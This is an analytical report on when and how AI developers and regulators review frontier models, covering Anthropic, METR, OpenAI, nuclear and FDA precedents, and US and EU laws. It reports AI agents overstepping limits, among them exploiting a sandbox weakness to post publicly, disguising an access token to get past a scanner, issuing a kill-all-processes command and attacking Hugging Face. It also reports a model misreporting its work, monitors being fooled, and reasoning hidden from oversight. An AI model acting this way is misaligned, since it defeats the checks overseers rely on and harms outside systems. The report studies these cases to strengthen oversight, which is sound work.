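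In other respects, the report was already out of date when it was published. It did not have to cover Claude Opus 5, which customers were already using, because Anthropic had released that model after the coverage date. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

### What METR disputed

METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March 2026, with access to the unredacted text and other non-public information. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. It also assessed whether Anthropic had good reasons for its redactions and whether they hid anything relevant to METR's disagreements. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR reviewed the second version too.

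METR was more critical of the argument about automated research in the first Risk Report. Anthropic had to show that there was little risk of Opus 4.6 and its weaker models causing a catastrophe by speeding up research. METR wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. Its reviewers had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, read a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to change the public text as a result. The review could improve the record, but it appeared in May, more than two months after the report, which was too late to influence any decisions Anthropic had made in the meantime.

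The dispute became more serious with the August report, in which Anthropic said its models had not crossed the threshold for automated research. METR spent 11 weeks examining this claim, with access to internal test scores, information on training, and interviews with researchers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR finds it plausible that these models had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's early warning threshold.

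METR based this partly on a separate analysis of the company's pace. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and attributed perhaps 80% of it to AI's help with research. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, puts METR's range for the speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times.

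Anthropic's threshold of double speed lies inside that range, slightly above the best estimate, so the evidence does not settle whether the company had crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the formal review. She wrote that, from her reading of her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and adds that the internal models matter a great deal. The data from the public models alone could be explained as a single jump at Mythos followed by ordinary progress, but the unreleased models make that explanation hard to maintain.

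The disagreement matters because a model above the threshold counts as highly capable, which can make outside review compulsory. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so a company that is too optimistic also exempts itself from review by outsiders who might correct it. Anthropic invited METR to review anyway, and deserves credit for that. A better rule would require review whenever the company cannot confidently rule out that it has crossed the threshold.

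Readers cannot fully check METR's judgement either. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether this affected the findings. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that "we redacted a lot". He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean the public must trust METR where it previously had to trust Anthropic. McCandlish also promised a company report on the speed of progress and on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

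The review appeared 83 days after the August report and 113 days after its coverage date. METR probably needed that long to study the evidence. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, and METR had seen scores for three internal models that were better than any publicly available model. A detailed outside review can easily arrive when the next report is almost due, so it may be most useful for correcting the methods the company uses in that next report.

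### METR's report on four developers

A company's own report does not show whether its competitors have similar problems. In early 2026, METR instead ran a pilot assessment with four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risk of rogue deployments, in which AI agents operate inside a company without its permission or effective oversight. It covers the agents that the companies used themselves, whether or not the models had been released to customers.

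METR set an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March and published the report on 19 May. The window worked much like a coverage date, except that the same one applied to all four companies. METR had access to internal models and surveyed 349 staff, so it had evidence beyond what the companies wrote about themselves. The window also usefully included the first three weeks in which Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview.

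A METR researcher working inside Anthropic tested the software that the company uses to watch its agents for severe misbehaviour, by acting as a misbehaving model would. According to METR's June 2026 progress report, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors, because they do much of their planning in text that the company can read.

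This result is somewhat reassuring about models of early 2026 but gives clear reason to worry about later ones. If a future model could plan without writing its thoughts down, the main reason for confidence would disappear, even if the monitors stayed the same. Anthropic could make this capability a condition for an off-cycle update. A release review would probably miss it, because customers' requests do not go through the monitoring that protects the company's own work.

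METR wrote the conclusions, but the companies had some control over which confidential details readers could see. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to the report's conclusions. This is more useful than a general assurance of independence because readers can tell which findings to treat with more caution.

The main weaknesses are voluntary participation and delay. The four companies volunteered, and developers that expect a bad result have the least reason to do so. The report appeared 64 days after the window closed, while Anthropic's limit for its own reports is 30 days. Comparing four companies and agreeing on redactions with each takes time. Such an exercise could set a common standard once or twice a year, but each developer would still need something faster for its own decisions.

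### Updates after events, with a deadline as a backstop

Delaney and colleagues propose a faster procedure for models that a developer uses internally. For each system, the developer asks three questions:

1. Is the system in scope? If it isn't capable or widely used enough to pose a serious risk, it needs no report.
2. Has anything invalidated the earlier safety case? If so, the developer updates its report within 14 days.
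3. Have three months passed since the last report? If so, the developer writes a new one, even if it knows of nothing that invalidates the old safety case.

Suppose a developer's safety case relies on agents being unable to change training code without an engineer's approval. If the developer removes the approval step, the argument no longer holds and the 14 days begin. The developer can carry on if it only gives the agents another set of research papers, because the argument still holds. The developer therefore needs to write down the conditions on which its safety case depends, so that staff who change a permission will know if they have undermined it.

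The three-month deadline is meant to catch the combined effect of changes that each look too small to invalidate anything. For example, if a developer updates its safety case only after a change that raises risk by at least 10%, it could make nine changes in three months that each raise risk by 8% without triggering an update. If the effects multiply, the risk would about double (1.08^9 ≈ 2). After a year at the same pace, it would be about 16 times as high as at the start. Reviewers would notice the doubling at a three-month review if they compared the system with the one they last assessed rather than with last week's version.

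The example shows only that a threshold for individual changes does not limit their combined risk. It is simplified, since no one can measure the risk from AI agents to within 8%, and some changes will make a system safer. A developer could try to keep a running total, but its staff would have to recognise every relevant change and know how the changes interact. It is easier to have everyone stop and review the whole system on a fixed date.

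The deadline also helps when a safety case has failed without anyone noticing. OpenAI was unaware for up to 55 days that an agent had entered the Australian Medicare portal, so a rule requiring an update after discovery could not have produced one sooner. In a scheduled review, someone could have asked the team that ran the tests whether internal agents were still unable to reach outside systems, though this might not have uncovered the breach.

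Claude Mythos Preview illustrates how much a deadline's starting point matters. If the model invalidated Anthropic's earlier argument on 24 February 2026, the day staff began using it, Delaney and colleagues' procedure would have required an update by 10 March. Anthropic's current rule would have required one by 26 March, if the company had recognised the greater risk immediately. Anthropic published its detailed analysis on 7 April. The comparison is slightly unfair, since Anthropic had already done its 24-hour check and a public document takes longer to prepare. The people who control access could receive an update first, with a public version later.

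Three months may still be too short for a thorough assessment, as Anthropic's experience with rushed testing in 2023 and 2024 suggests, but California's law provides for quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. A developer could check the assumptions of its safety case every three months and repeat the most laborious tests every six. If a quarterly check found that an important assumption had failed, the developer would repeat those tests early.

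### Ten-yearly reviews of nuclear plants

Nuclear operators have a similar problem with small changes. They replace pumps, rewrite procedures and move equipment, and engineers check the safety of each change. After hundreds of acceptable changes, the plant can still differ considerably from the one described in the original safety case. Many countries therefore require a periodic safety review of the whole plant, usually every ten years.

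The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends that nuclear plant operators examine 14 safety factors, including the plant's design and actual condition, ageing, hazards such as floods, human factors, emergency planning, and the organisation's safety culture. The operator then considers the findings together, because two weaknesses that are tolerable separately may be dangerous in combination, and decides which improvements are reasonable. The regulator assesses the result.

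This kind of review finds things that reviews of single modifications tend to miss. Steel becomes brittle and cables deteriorate even if nobody modifies them. New research may show that a severe flood is more likely than the designers believed. Engineers may have retired without passing on the reasons for an unusual procedure. Operators also compare the old plant with modern safety standards, whereas someone reviewing a new pump may only ask whether it is as safe as the one it replaces.

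AI developers face versions of most of these problems. A company may leave an old model online after attackers have published reliable ways around its filters. It may grant exceptions to a security rule until hardly anyone has to follow it, or lose the only people who understood why a monitor ignored certain actions. Because the old model itself hasn't changed, a system that reviews only changes would miss it. In a periodic review, the company should judge its old models and access rules by its current standards, including those that passed review when they were introduced.

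The United States does not require these ten-yearly reviews. Its regulator relies on continuous inspection and a separate review when an operator wants to extend its licence. This is a reasonable alternative if inspectors have permanent access and the authority to demand changes. Few AI developers have such outside inspectors, so they need scheduled reviews more.

The ten-year interval is too long for AI. It works for reactors because their basic design stays the same for decades and many important problems, such as ageing, develop slowly. Between February and July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model changed from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, then to Mythos 5 and Model 2. Even an annual review can be too slow. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explain why they had to update their international survey in October 2025, nine months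 after its first edition. In January, models that reason before answering were a recent development with uncertain implications, but by October all the major developers were training their models to do this.

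## Reviewing one model before training, internal use and release

A developer can train a model, use it internally and release it between two company-wide reports, so each of those decisions needs its own review. OpenAI now does roughly this. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires the model to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Reviewers have better evidence at each successive review, but refusing approval prevents less harm.

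| Checkpoint | Question | Evidence available | Who decides | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before and during training | Can the developer carry out this run without the model causing harm along the way? | Smaller models, earlier versions, samples of the training tasks, tests of containment and monitoring | In OpenAI's proposal, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist | The run starts later, changes or goes back to a checkpoint |
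| Before internal use | Can staff and agents use this model with these permissions? | Tests of the trained model, replays of real work, a trial with a small group | At Anthropic, research leadership | Most staff keep using the previous model |
| Before release | Can these customers have this model in this form? | The earlier evidence, the record of internal use, outside tests | Senior executives | Customers wait or get a restricted version, while internal use may continue |

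### Before and during training

A safety case usually concerns a finished system, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, which includes designing, training and fine-tuning. A developer would then have to explain why a training run is safe enough without yet having the resulting model.

OpenAI proposed something similar on 28 September 2026, eight days after an agent in one of its training runs got around the company's internet restrictions. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier RL run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that anyone can yet make a safety case for frontier training as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds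 its own complexity.

The guidelines apply only to RL. By that stage, pre-training has produced a base model that reviewers can test, although RL will change it considerably. Before pre-training, reviewers have only smaller models and forecasts.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes the proposal's three groups of safeguards: alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training is meant to keep the model from learning bad behaviour during training. In RL, a model may find a way to earn the reward without properly doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The reward then reinforces that behaviour. OpenAI recommends that people and AI agents check the training tasks for ways to do this, and that automated graders penalise models for it. The graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because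 a model penalised for what it wrote there could learn to hide its intentions. Developers should also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set a limit above which it cannot proceed to the next stage.

To test containment, OpenAI would have checkpoints from frontier runs attack the sandboxes, or isolated environments, in which training takes place, and every service the model could access, such as a store of saved web pages. By November OpenAI had gone further and concluded that developers should train frontier models without live internet access.

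Monitoring covers whatever gets past the other two. OpenAI recommends a live system that catches as many misaligned actions as possible, records that no agent can alter, and alerts that can pause a run automatically. The company had already built much of this by August. It described detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. It said this takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. That could give a developer a reason to switch the monitors off, so it is worth checking that they stay on.

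Reviewers can test many of these safeguards before the run starts. They can have the company's strongest existing model attack the sandbox, replay old incidents through the monitors and inspect a sample of the training tasks. If the safeguards hold, they are probably enough for a model about as capable as the attacker. The tests do not show whether the safeguards would hold against the more capable model the run is meant to produce, or what habits that model will acquire.

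The claims that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, plans to examine at OpenAI illustrate the difference. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four:

- Training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not draw out subversion.
- The model has not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

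Reviewers can examine part of the first claim before training by studying the tasks and graders, but they need the trained model to examine the rest.

A training case therefore has to expire during the run. Early safety frameworks set the interval between tests by effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), OpenAI's framework required new tests at every twofold increase, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a tenfold increase, OpenAI's rule would have required tests at 2, 4 and 8 times the starting level, and the other two would have required them once each.

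*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* favours the shorter interval. It cites in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in a prompt, which fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute. Another ability could conceivably change the risk within a threefold increase. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a good reason not to wait for a sixfold increase. Hastings-Woodhouse would also require reports on a fixed schedule and whenever a model shows a listed capability at a level well below the one that would stop development. She designed this for a hypothetical government project, but a company could use the same triggers. They suit RL better than a trigger based on compute alone, because a fairly small RL run can change behaviour a great deal.

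Under OpenAI's guidelines, as Mowshowitz summarises them in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve a run. Staff would also record their disagreements and imagine beforehand how the run might fail. Mowshowitz would add vetoes for the board and for technical staff, so that the power to stop a run is not held at only one level of management. Because a board vote on every run would be slow, the company could reserve it for its largest runs and let any of the three officers stop a smaller one alone.

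Refusing approval at this stage mostly delays work and leaves chips idle. A refusal works best if the developer has agreed beforehand on what would lift it. The if-then commitments in most safety frameworks can set those conditions, and Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) proposes using them to delay development as well as deployment. OpenAI's hold on its largest planned run in August 2026, pending evidence from smaller runs, was a conditional refusal.

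Stopping a run that has begun depends on how fast people react. Under OpenAI's rule from August, if a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 20 September, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitor raised the alarm 15 minutes after the agent reached a public chatbot, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The alert may have belonged to a less urgent class. If it didn't, the response took about two hours longer than the rule allowed, which is a strong argument for the automatic pause OpenAI proposed the following week.

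Sean Heelan, a security researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that OpenAI assumes its training must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks a company should train only if it can guarantee that its agents will not interfere with anyone else's systems. Mowshowitz would accept some expected damage if it were limited and OpenAI paid for it, but not if it could be catastrophic. Cutting off internet access moves OpenAI closer to Heelan's position, although agents could still interfere with other systems if the isolation failed.

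Mowshowitz also worries that a safety case based on a list of risks will leave out the ones nobody thought of. He would count it as an incident as soon as a model intends or attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. That seems right for training, where researchers can see from a blocked attempt what the model is learning.

### Before internal use

Once the model exists, reviewers can test it directly and have to decide what it may do inside the company. Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence into means (what the model can do), motive (whether it tends to misbehave) and opportunity (what its permissions and the monitoring allow). They apply the same categories to employees, who might misuse or steal the model.

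Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview mostly examined the model's motives. Specialists replayed real requests, tempted the model to steal weights and audited its behaviour while suppressing its ability to recognise a test. Their check for deliberate underperformance also helped them assess its means, because capability tests are useless if a model hides its abilities. Anthropic limited the model's opportunities by keeping it out of internal agent tools, but only until the review ended.

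The review of Mythos Preview was an alignment review, so it did not set out to measure what a malicious employee could do with the model. Delaney and colleagues would want to know how many people had each level of access, how the company vetted them, and how much more they could do with the model than with public ones. Those questions mattered because Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting security holes. Anthropic may have addressed them elsewhere, and Delaney and colleagues advise sending such details to regulators in confidence.

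The 24 hours were a sensible first filter but too short to justify wider access on their own. A limited trial could have followed. Suppose 50 staff each run 20 sessions a day with a new model, for a total of 1,000 sessions a day. After 30 days without a serious incident, the developer could be about 95% confident that such incidents occur in fewer than one session in 10,000. This estimate assumes that the sessions are independent and resemble later use, and that someone would notice an incident.

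In July 2026, OpenAI described a limited trial of its model for long tasks. Earlier models gave up when a sandbox blocked them, but the trial showed that this one often kept trying. While working on a public benchmark, it had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The benchmark's own instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub.

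In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private answers to a problem. A scanner blocked it after recognising an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together when its program ran. It wrote that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so OpenAI added a monitor for whole sequences of actions.

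The model had tended to forget instructions during long tasks, so while access was paused, OpenAI also trained it to retain them. The new monitor can pause a session and ask the user to review it. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

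This was a good response, but the replay is weak evidence about failures OpenAI had not yet seen, because the company designed the safeguards with the replayed failures in mind. The severity ratings are also questionable. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop on a machine, and the command had no effect only because it timed out. Reviewers should rate an action like that by what it would have done if it had worked.

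The restored access also covered only part of OpenAI's use of its models. The company published its account on 20 July, the day it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face during a separate cyber test. It later explained that it had mainly monitored internal deployments and frontier RL runs, and not every use of a model with tools. A developer that approves a model for staff use should therefore state which other activities, such as safety testing, the approval does not cover.

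If reviewers refuse internal use, staff keep working with the previous model, so a refusal at this stage is less disruptive than a later one. But the trial itself may already have had lasting effects. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, yet other participants had seen the model's method and used it to set a series of new records. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same benchmark, set one of them. The leak was harmless, but OpenAI could not have taken back a leaked password or piece of malware either. Trial users should therefore begin with tasks that need no outside access and no secrets.

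### Reviewing only what has changed

Release reviews now come so often that reviewers could not repeat every test each time. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna later that month, and had planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and said that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. If reviewers can safely reuse old results, they have more time to examine what is new in a model.

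OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much a full review involves. It includes tests of jailbreaks, health advice, deception, obedience to restrictions and unintended communication between agents, as well as evaluations by Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. About 27 pages cover how well people can monitor the model, and less than one covers internal deployment. Adding a filter will leave much of this unchanged, but training a new base model could change almost all of it.

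| Change | Evidence that may still hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New filter or standing instructions | What the underlying model can do | Jailbreaks, especially attempts to get past the new filter |
| New tool or wider permissions | What the model knows | Harm the model could do with the tool, and whether monitoring covers it |
| Further post-training | Choices about pre-training data | Capabilities, honesty, respect for limits, readability of reasoning |
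| New group of users | What the model can do | Whether the safeguards suit these users' skills and intentions |
| New base model | Security of the servers, if the model needs no stronger protection | Nearly everything else |

An old test result can become unreliable even when nothing in the table has changed. The model may have learned to recognise the test, or attackers may have found a new kind of jailbreak that the test doesn't cover. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that a November 2026 Anthropic paper found that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves over a conversation. A good score on such a test would be weak evidence for the safety of a model that now works through long conversations.

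Before reusing an earlier conclusion, reviewers should also check what it relied on. In OpenAI's tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety boundaries, but people could learn less from its written reasoning, according to 吕 (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Astra completes many tasks with less explicit reasoning, and may write less of it when it detects monitoring. If an argument for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on monitors reading the model's reasoning, OpenAI could not simply reuse it for Astra. The EU's exemption for models that are similarly safe to one already assessed raises the same problem.

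### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Reviewers can test whether a new model is riskier than the old one by giving both models the same tasks, tools and permissions, and running each task many times. They should test the old model with its current safeguards, and rerun it whenever they improve a test, because otherwise a difference in scores may come from the test rather than the models.

AISI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in simulations where the models could attack a software supplier, though nobody had asked them to. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, so these rates do not describe what happens when customers use the model.

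To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, reviewers need roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

runs of each model. For the two rates that AISI found, *n* is about 40. If one model misbehaved once in 100,000 runs and the other twice, *n* would be about 2.4 million. A comparison can therefore reveal that a model has become much worse at something fairly common, but it will usually miss a doubling of something very rare.

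AISI's result also seems to contradict OpenAI's finding that Astra respects boundaries better. Both could be right, because the weaker model may have attempted attacks it couldn't finish. Its lower rate would then partly reflect a lack of skill. Reviewers should count attempts and completed attacks separately. If attempts fall but completed attacks rise, the model is better behaved in one sense but more dangerous to deploy with the same permissions.

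Reviewers should compare each update with the last version that had a full review, because small losses add up. If a developer accepts any update that scores at most two percentage points below the previous version on a safety test, the score could fall by 20 points in ten updates. The same problem arises in drug trials that compare each new drug only with the latest one.

The developer therefore has to keep a runnable copy of the last fully reviewed version. It should also log every change since then, including new tools, and limit the total change. OpenAI partly follows this rule. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that the company reconsiders its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and revises them when post-training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations raise the risk. The six-month check should catch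 some gradual changes if reviewers start from the last full review.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar problem with medical software that manufacturers improve by retraining it. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan along with a product. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without a new application.

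In its guidance, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the specific changes it intends to make. The manufacturer also sets out how it will collect data, retrain the software, and test and introduce each change, and what results the software must achieve. It then assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they affect one another. If an update fails its tests, the manufacturer does not introduce it.

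For software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, a plan could let the manufacturer retrain the software on scans from other hospitals, as long as the new version still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a set of scans kept aside for testing. The manufacturer could not use the plan to make the software look for tumours as well, because that would change its intended use.

AI developers could use such plans for narrow, frequent changes, such as updates to the filters that stop a model from helping with biological weapons. A plan might let the safety team retrain a filter every week, provided that each new version blocks every jailbreak in an agreed collection, lets through at most as many dangerous answers as the last fully reviewed filter, and does not refuse too many harmless questions. The developer could then respond to a new jailbreak within about a week while keeping to standards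 that were set when no launch was approaching.

General-purpose models are harder to fit into the scheme. A stroke detector has one intended use and a right answer for each scan, while people use a language model for almost anything. Post-training can also change behavior it wasn't meant to change. OpenAI made GPT-6.1 Astra less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, but then faced a trade-off between persistence and keeping the model from exceeding its authority. In a written proposal, the change would have looked like a routine improvement.

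A change control plan for a model would work only under fairly strict conditions:

- The plan describes each permitted change precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether an update falls under it.
- The tests cover behaviour that the change is not supposed to affect, such as honesty and respect for permissions.
- The team that trains the update cannot see some of the tests.
- Reviewers compare each update with the last fully reviewed version.
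- The developer monitors the update in use and can withdraw it within hours, which rules out models whose weights it has published.
- The plan ends after a fixed period or number of updates.

No such plan would cover a new base model, an RL run that teaches a model to work alone for longer, or a tool that gives a model access to new systems. Nobody can list in advance the important side effects of changes that large.

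Someone independent also has to approve the plan. The FDA can refuse a manufacturer's plan and inspect its records. If an AI company's product team approves its own plan, the company has only given itself permission to skip later reviews. A safety committee that can refuse the plan would be better, and an outside reviewer would be better still.

### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's review of GPT-6 Astra changed how the company used and released the model. On 7 August 2026, after internal evaluations suggested that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyber capability, OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It prioritized moving safety and alignment work into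 more secure environments, and many other jobs were still paused eleven days later.

Astra turned out to be OpenAI's first model at the Critical level. By the company's definition, this means that with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown software flaws and devise new attacks on well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the pause. It gave access first to trusted cybersecurity organisations and limited advanced cyber tasks. It also strengthened security for the model's weights and added a monitor for misaligned behaviour when outside customers let the model use tools.

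This is good evidence that a late review can change how a model is released. Restricting users and tasks suits a cyber risk well, because defenders can benefit from the model while OpenAI refuses dangerous requests from everyone else. It is much harder to say how much harm the restriction prevented, since nobody can observe what attackers would have done with full access.

The review came too late to affect whether OpenAI should build a model with these abilities, because the company had already trained Astra. The project was its largest so far and used more than 100,000 chips for pre-training. Any work that staff and agents did with early versions before 7 August was done under the older controls. If OpenAI had required the stricter environments before starting the run, it might have avoided pausing so much work in August. It would have needed a forecast that Astra could reach the Critical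 level, but a modest probability would have justified the preparation.

Access limits also could not make the model's reasoning easier to monitor. According to 吕, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that monitoring written reasoning is fragile and becomes less effective as models improve. OpenAI is working on methods that examine a model's internal activity instead. An earlier review could have set a minimum standard for readable reasoning and tested the model against it at each checkpoint, while the researchers could still change the training.

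### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra altogether. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had regressed from GPT-6 Astra in two ways: it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Unlike the restriction on GPT-6 Astra, this decision depended directly on a comparison with the previous model. A review limited to whether the new model could do more would have missed the problem, since the model had improved in other respects.

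Limiting who could use the model would not have solved this. A trusted customer can promise not to attack anyone, but can't prevent the model from exceeding its instructions or misreporting its work. Retraining was the better remedy, and OpenAI had to discard only the last part of training. Mowshowitz, citing the Journal's report, notes that the company hopes to use the same base model for further RL runs. Those runs may avoid the deception if it came from the RL stage, but later versions could inherit it if it came partly from the base model, so reviewers should test the base model before OpenAI builds on it again.

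It is less clear how strongly the decision suggests that OpenAI would refuse an important release. Sam Altman described it as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and OpenAI had just released two other models, so postponing Astra's successor hurt the company less than cancelling Astra itself would have. The company also announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, at a time of heavy public scrutiny, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Still, OpenAI gave up a planned product because of its own safety tests, which is more than only adding a warning to a system card.

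Refusing to release the model could not undo anything it had done inside OpenAI during development, and did not by itself end internal use. Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, but that it has an "extremely high bar" for what it ships to users. A lower bar for internal use makes sense for a model that gives poor medical advice, since employees can ignore the advice. But if a model exceeds its authority and misreports what it has done, the internal bar should be at least as high as the bar for release, because inside the company the model may be able to reach training code and other models. Executives who refuse a release for these reasons should reconsider the model's internal permissions the same day and have someone check the work it has already done.

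## Review dates set by law

Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research a week before the coverage date of its August 2026 Risk Report, which it could do because it had written the rule. Developers have much less control over legal deadlines. Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to assess severe risks, and each law sets dates for some of those assessments.

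The laws have a lot in common with developers' existing policies. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared state bills with European and voluntary rules up to June 2026. It found that the strictest American proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. All three state laws are built around safety frameworks, which the leading developers already had.

### Coverage and deadlines

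The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

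The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the first version in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original text with text very close to California's.

Illinois followed with a law signed on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes all three laws as using the same core template. The Illinois law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly, SB 315), adds a yearly independent audit.

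The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Officials can also designate smaller models. A Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply. Signing it is voluntary, but Delaney and colleagues note that developers who don't sign still have to show that they comply with the Act.

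The table gives the state laws as signed or last amended between September 2025 and July 2026, and the Code as published in July 2025.

| Law | What the developer reviews | Deadline | Who sees the result | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Safety framework | Once a year; material changes published within 30 days | The public | $1 million per violation |
| California | A new or substantially modified model | At or before release | The public | $1 million per violation |
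| California | Risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | The same three things | As in California, but the state must agree to any other schedule for internal use | The public; for internal use, an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
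| Illinois, framework from January 2028 | The same three things | As in California, with some state control over the schedule for internal use | The public; for internal use, the state's emergency management agency | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois, from January 2028 | Its compliance with the law, through an outside auditor | Once a year; published within 30 days of receiving the report | The public, with redactions, and the state | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
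| EU Code of Practice | Safety framework | At least every 12 months | The EU's AI Office | For breaching the Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
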